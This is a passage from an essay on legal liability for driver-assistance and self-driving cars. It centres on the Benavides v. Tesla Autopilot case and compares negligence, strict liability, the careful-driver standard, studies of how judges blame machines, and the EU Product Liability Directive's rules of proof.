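| Replay with altered inputs | Whether sensible testing would have exposed the fault | Whether another design would have prevented the crash |
| Earlier failures | Whether the company knew of the danger | Whether the misuse was foreseeable |

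The tests by Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, show how hard it is to design a fair replay. In one set, he recreated the junction at night, with its signs, flashing light and a black 2010 Tahoe, and had test cars approach at McGee's speed. He wanted to show that no car from 2019 would have avoided the crash, but he left driver assistance off in all of them because Tesla maintained that McGee had overridden it. The plaintiffs objected that Autopilot had been on. Bloom allowed the tests and said she would probably tell the jury about the difference. She excluded an easier set, in which cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight.

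A more informative test would run the car's 2019 software in a simulation of the junction and change one detail at a time. If the car brakes when McGee's foot is off the accelerator, his override mattered. If it still doesn't brake at 45 mph, his speeding probably doesn't explain the failure. If it brakes with a software version that Tesla had ready before the crash, the plaintiffs have a feasible alternative design. Testers would need to check the simulation against real drives, since the software may respond differently to a simulated Tahoe.

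None of these tests would show whether McGee would have put down his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. A court needs evidence about how drivers behave, such as how often they look away with and without the system. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that she knew of no specific study showing that Tesla drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often.

### When nobody can tell which system failed

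Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI strains negligence law. A person is usually negligent only if she could have foreseen the harm and acted to prevent it. If she uses a system whose errors she can't predict or recognise, it is hard to say what a reasonable person would have done differently. The victim may then have no one to blame, even though the system caused the harm.

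His argument doesn't help McGee, who only needed to look up. It applies much better to a doctor who follows a sepsis alarm she can't check. It would also apply to a driver who was watching the road when Autopilot suddenly steered the wrong way and left her half a second to react.

Opacity caused a different problem in *Benavides*. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because outsiders couldn't follow how the systems depended on each other. But the plaintiffs didn't need an answer, because their complaints about the type of road and the lax monitoring concerned simple design choices. Jurors could understand these without knowing how the software recognised a Tahoe.

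That will be harder in a case about a fully driverless car. If the car is allowed on the road and has no driver to monitor, the plaintiff may have to show what went wrong inside the software. Product liability still helps her, since she doesn't have to prove that an engineer should have foreseen the particular error. But she needs some standard for judging whether the car should have done better.

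### Comparing the machine with a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver. The principles help determine which cars may drive themselves and how regulators monitor them afterwards.

Compensation falls under an earlier British law, from 2018, rather than the Act. If an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims therefore don't have to prove that the software was at fault before the insurer pays them.

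A careful driver would have stopped at the junction in Key Largo, so a self-driving car that didn't stop there would clearly fail this standard. But the 2019 Autopilot wouldn't count as self-driving under the Act, because a person had to monitor it. The standard works well for ordinary duties such as stopping at signs, because jurors know what drivers should do. Waymo's reference driver is an attempt to quantify the standard for emergencies.

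The human standard works less well where people and machines have different strengths. Suppose a car's radar detects a pedestrian in thick fog, but its software ignores the signal and the car hits her. A careful human couldn't have seen her, so the car meets the human standard even though its maker missed an easy chance to save her. Conversely, a car might brake hard for a harmless plastic bag, which no careful driver would do, and still be much safer than that driver overall.

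### A reasonable machine

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that once a manufacturer shows its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should apply negligence instead of strict liability and ask whether the system's behaviour was reasonable. He argues that the present rules discourage safer technology, because a company is strictly liable for its machine's defects while a human driver is liable only if she was careless. He thinks courts might eventually hold human drivers to the machine's standard.

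Abbott's condition matters because, without it, courts could have compared the 2019 Autopilot only with other driver-assistance systems. Tesla could then have argued that its system was as reasonable as the rest because all of them would have hit the Tahoe. A whole industry could escape liability this way for missing something that a sober person would have seen. But Autopilot needed a supervisor, so it presumably had not met the condition, and strict liability would still apply.

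Even when a system is safer, someone has to decide what it can reasonably be expected to do. Jurors can judge human drivers from their own experience of driving, but that experience doesn't tell them what an automated system can do. They would depend on experts who compare how different systems handle the same recorded traffic conflicts, and those experts would need access to competitors' software. If only one or two companies sell driverless cars in a city, there may be little to compare, and a fault that both share would look normal.

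### The best system on the market

A court could instead compare a car with the best one available. In *Benavides*, this would have favoured the plaintiffs on whether Tesla should have restricted the roads where its system could be used, because General Motors' system already had that restriction. It would probably not have helped them on emergency braking if Tesla was right that no car could have stopped.

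The best automated driving system often varies by task. One car may be best at spotting pedestrians in the dark and another at avoiding needless braking. These goals may conflict, since a car that brakes at every doubtful shape will detect more pedestrians but also cause more rear-end collisions. A plaintiff could compare the defendant's car with whichever car would have avoided her crash. If courts accepted that comparison, every manufacturer would be liable for failing to match the best car at each task, even though no car on the market is best at all of them.

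It is fairer to ask whether the company could feasibly have improved its system than to compare the system with the best product. The plaintiff would have to show that the company could have made a particular change at the time, and that the change would have done more good than harm across all driving. It is still sensible to require the car to drive at least as well as a careful driver, because a company shouldn't be able to excuse a car that runs stop signs by pointing out that its rivals' cars do too.

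### Whether a safer car can be blamed for every crash

Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor raised a related worry in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012). The more crashes a machine can avoid, the easier it is to argue that it should have avoided the one in question. After almost any crash, an expert can find a change to the code that would have prevented it, and making that change seems a small burden compared with the victim's injuries. In Santa Monica, driving about 1 mph slower might have been enough to prevent the crash.

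Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 crashes and are liable for 600 of them, at $100,000 each. Driverless cars cover the same distance with only 100 crashes, but courts hold the manufacturer liable for all 100. Total compensation falls from $60 million to $10 million, but the manufacturer pays all of it, when it used to pay little or nothing. It could recover this by charging more for its cars, since their owners should need less insurance. A single punitive award of $200 million would be much harder to absorb.

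The worry is strongest if courts look only at the crash in front of them. Suppose a setting that brakes for any object beside a dark road would have saved this victim. If it prevents ten serious crashes a year and causes 30, the company was right to leave it out. American judges sometimes express the duty of care as a formula, which says that a precaution is due if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

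The calculation has to cover everyone the precaution affects, including people it would injure, and use only what the company could have known beforehand. Replaying thousands of recorded conflicts with the changed software would give a court much better numbers than an expert's opinion about one crash.

*Benavides* is a poor example of Marchant's problem. The NTSB had already recommended the restriction and another carmaker had adopted it, so the plaintiffs didn't have to find an obscure line of code afterward. Tesla could still argue that Autopilot prevented other crashes on such roads, but it would need reliable data on how people drive there without it.

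### How judges and the public judge machines

These standards may matter less if people are harsher on machines. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on 967 judges, mostly American trial judges attending training conferences. Each judge read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because of glare from a mirrored building. The glare interfered with the driver's vision in one version and with the self-driving car's sensors in the other. The judges also read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

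In one experiment, 531 judges assessed fault in an accident involving a taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. They put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. The gap could matter a great deal because, under the rules in the study, a pedestrian who is more than half to blame gets nothing. In the self-driving version, 67% of judges put at least half of the fault on the taxi, compared with 51% in the human-driven version.

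In the other experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 judges had to decide only how much to award for the victim's pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human driver, but the median was $100,000 in both cases. Most of the difference in averages came from extreme awards. When the car drove itself, 6% of judges awarded $0, compared with 13% when a person drove. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them said they needed more information.

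| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who put at least half of the fault on the taxi | 67% | 51% |
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |

César Hidalgo and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments for *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They wrote dozens of scenarios and randomly assigned participants to versions in which either a person or a machine took the same action. In one, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000, and the decision-maker can save half the people for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. Both options save 5,000 people on average. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged an algorithm more harshly than a politician who had made the same choice. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people tend to judge humans by their intentions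 and machines by their outcomes.

The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods calls this attitude "robophobia", and Rachlinski and Wistrich quote his view that it is pervasive. Woods considers it a harmful bias because it leads people to reject machines that perform better than the humans they would replace.

But a harsher judgement isn't always biased. Engineers can prepare for glare months in advance, whereas a driver meets it without warning, so a judge could reasonably expect more of the car. The study's clearest result, the harsher judgement of the car, can therefore be explained at least partly without bias. Paying a victim more for the same pain because a machine caused it is much harder to defend, but the evidence for higher awards is weaker, given the equal medians and the many missing answers.

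An experiment cited by Rachlinski and Wistrich suggests that when a human and a machine share control and both make mistakes, people blame the machine less. The *Benavides* jury also put twice as much fault on McGee as on Tesla. It then punished Tesla heavily, but the case for punishment rested on what the company knew and had failed to change. We can't tell from one verdict whether the jurors would have been more lenient if the product had been a faulty seat belt.

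### The European Union's new rules on proof

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and, like American strict liability, doesn't require the victim to prove carelessness. Its main change for a case like *Benavides* is to make a defect easier to prove.

A claimant first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could have helped the Spanish judges who received the TCAS source code in several volumes. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

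Sometimes a claimant has the records but still can't prove her case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. The court can also presume, on the same basis, that the defect caused the harm. The company may then try to disprove either presumption. The rule addresses problems like the difficulty Cummings had in working out why the brakes hadn't engaged.

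How much this helps will vary between countries. In Ireland, a claimant in a civil case only has to show that her account is more likely than not, so a presumption that depends on likelihood may add little. German judges normally have to be convinced that the claimant's account is true, so the new rule could decide a case there. The phrase "excessively difficult" is vague enough that lawyers in either country could dispute its meaning for some years.

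The directive also limits comparison with the best system, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Companies still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Another defence, much like the one that protected the TCAS makers, covers defects caused by complying with legal requirements. But a carmaker that still controls a car's software after selling it can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

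Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as McGee, was also careless. If the directive had applied, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo their full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts usually award far less than $129 million for such injuries, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

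The European Commission had also proposed easier rules of proof for negligence claims involving AI, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal. Claimants must therefore still rely on national law to show that a company or user was careless. The directive also doesn't cover cars already on the road, so someone hit in 2030 by a car sold in November 2026 would have to sue under the 1985 rules, which have no such presumptions.
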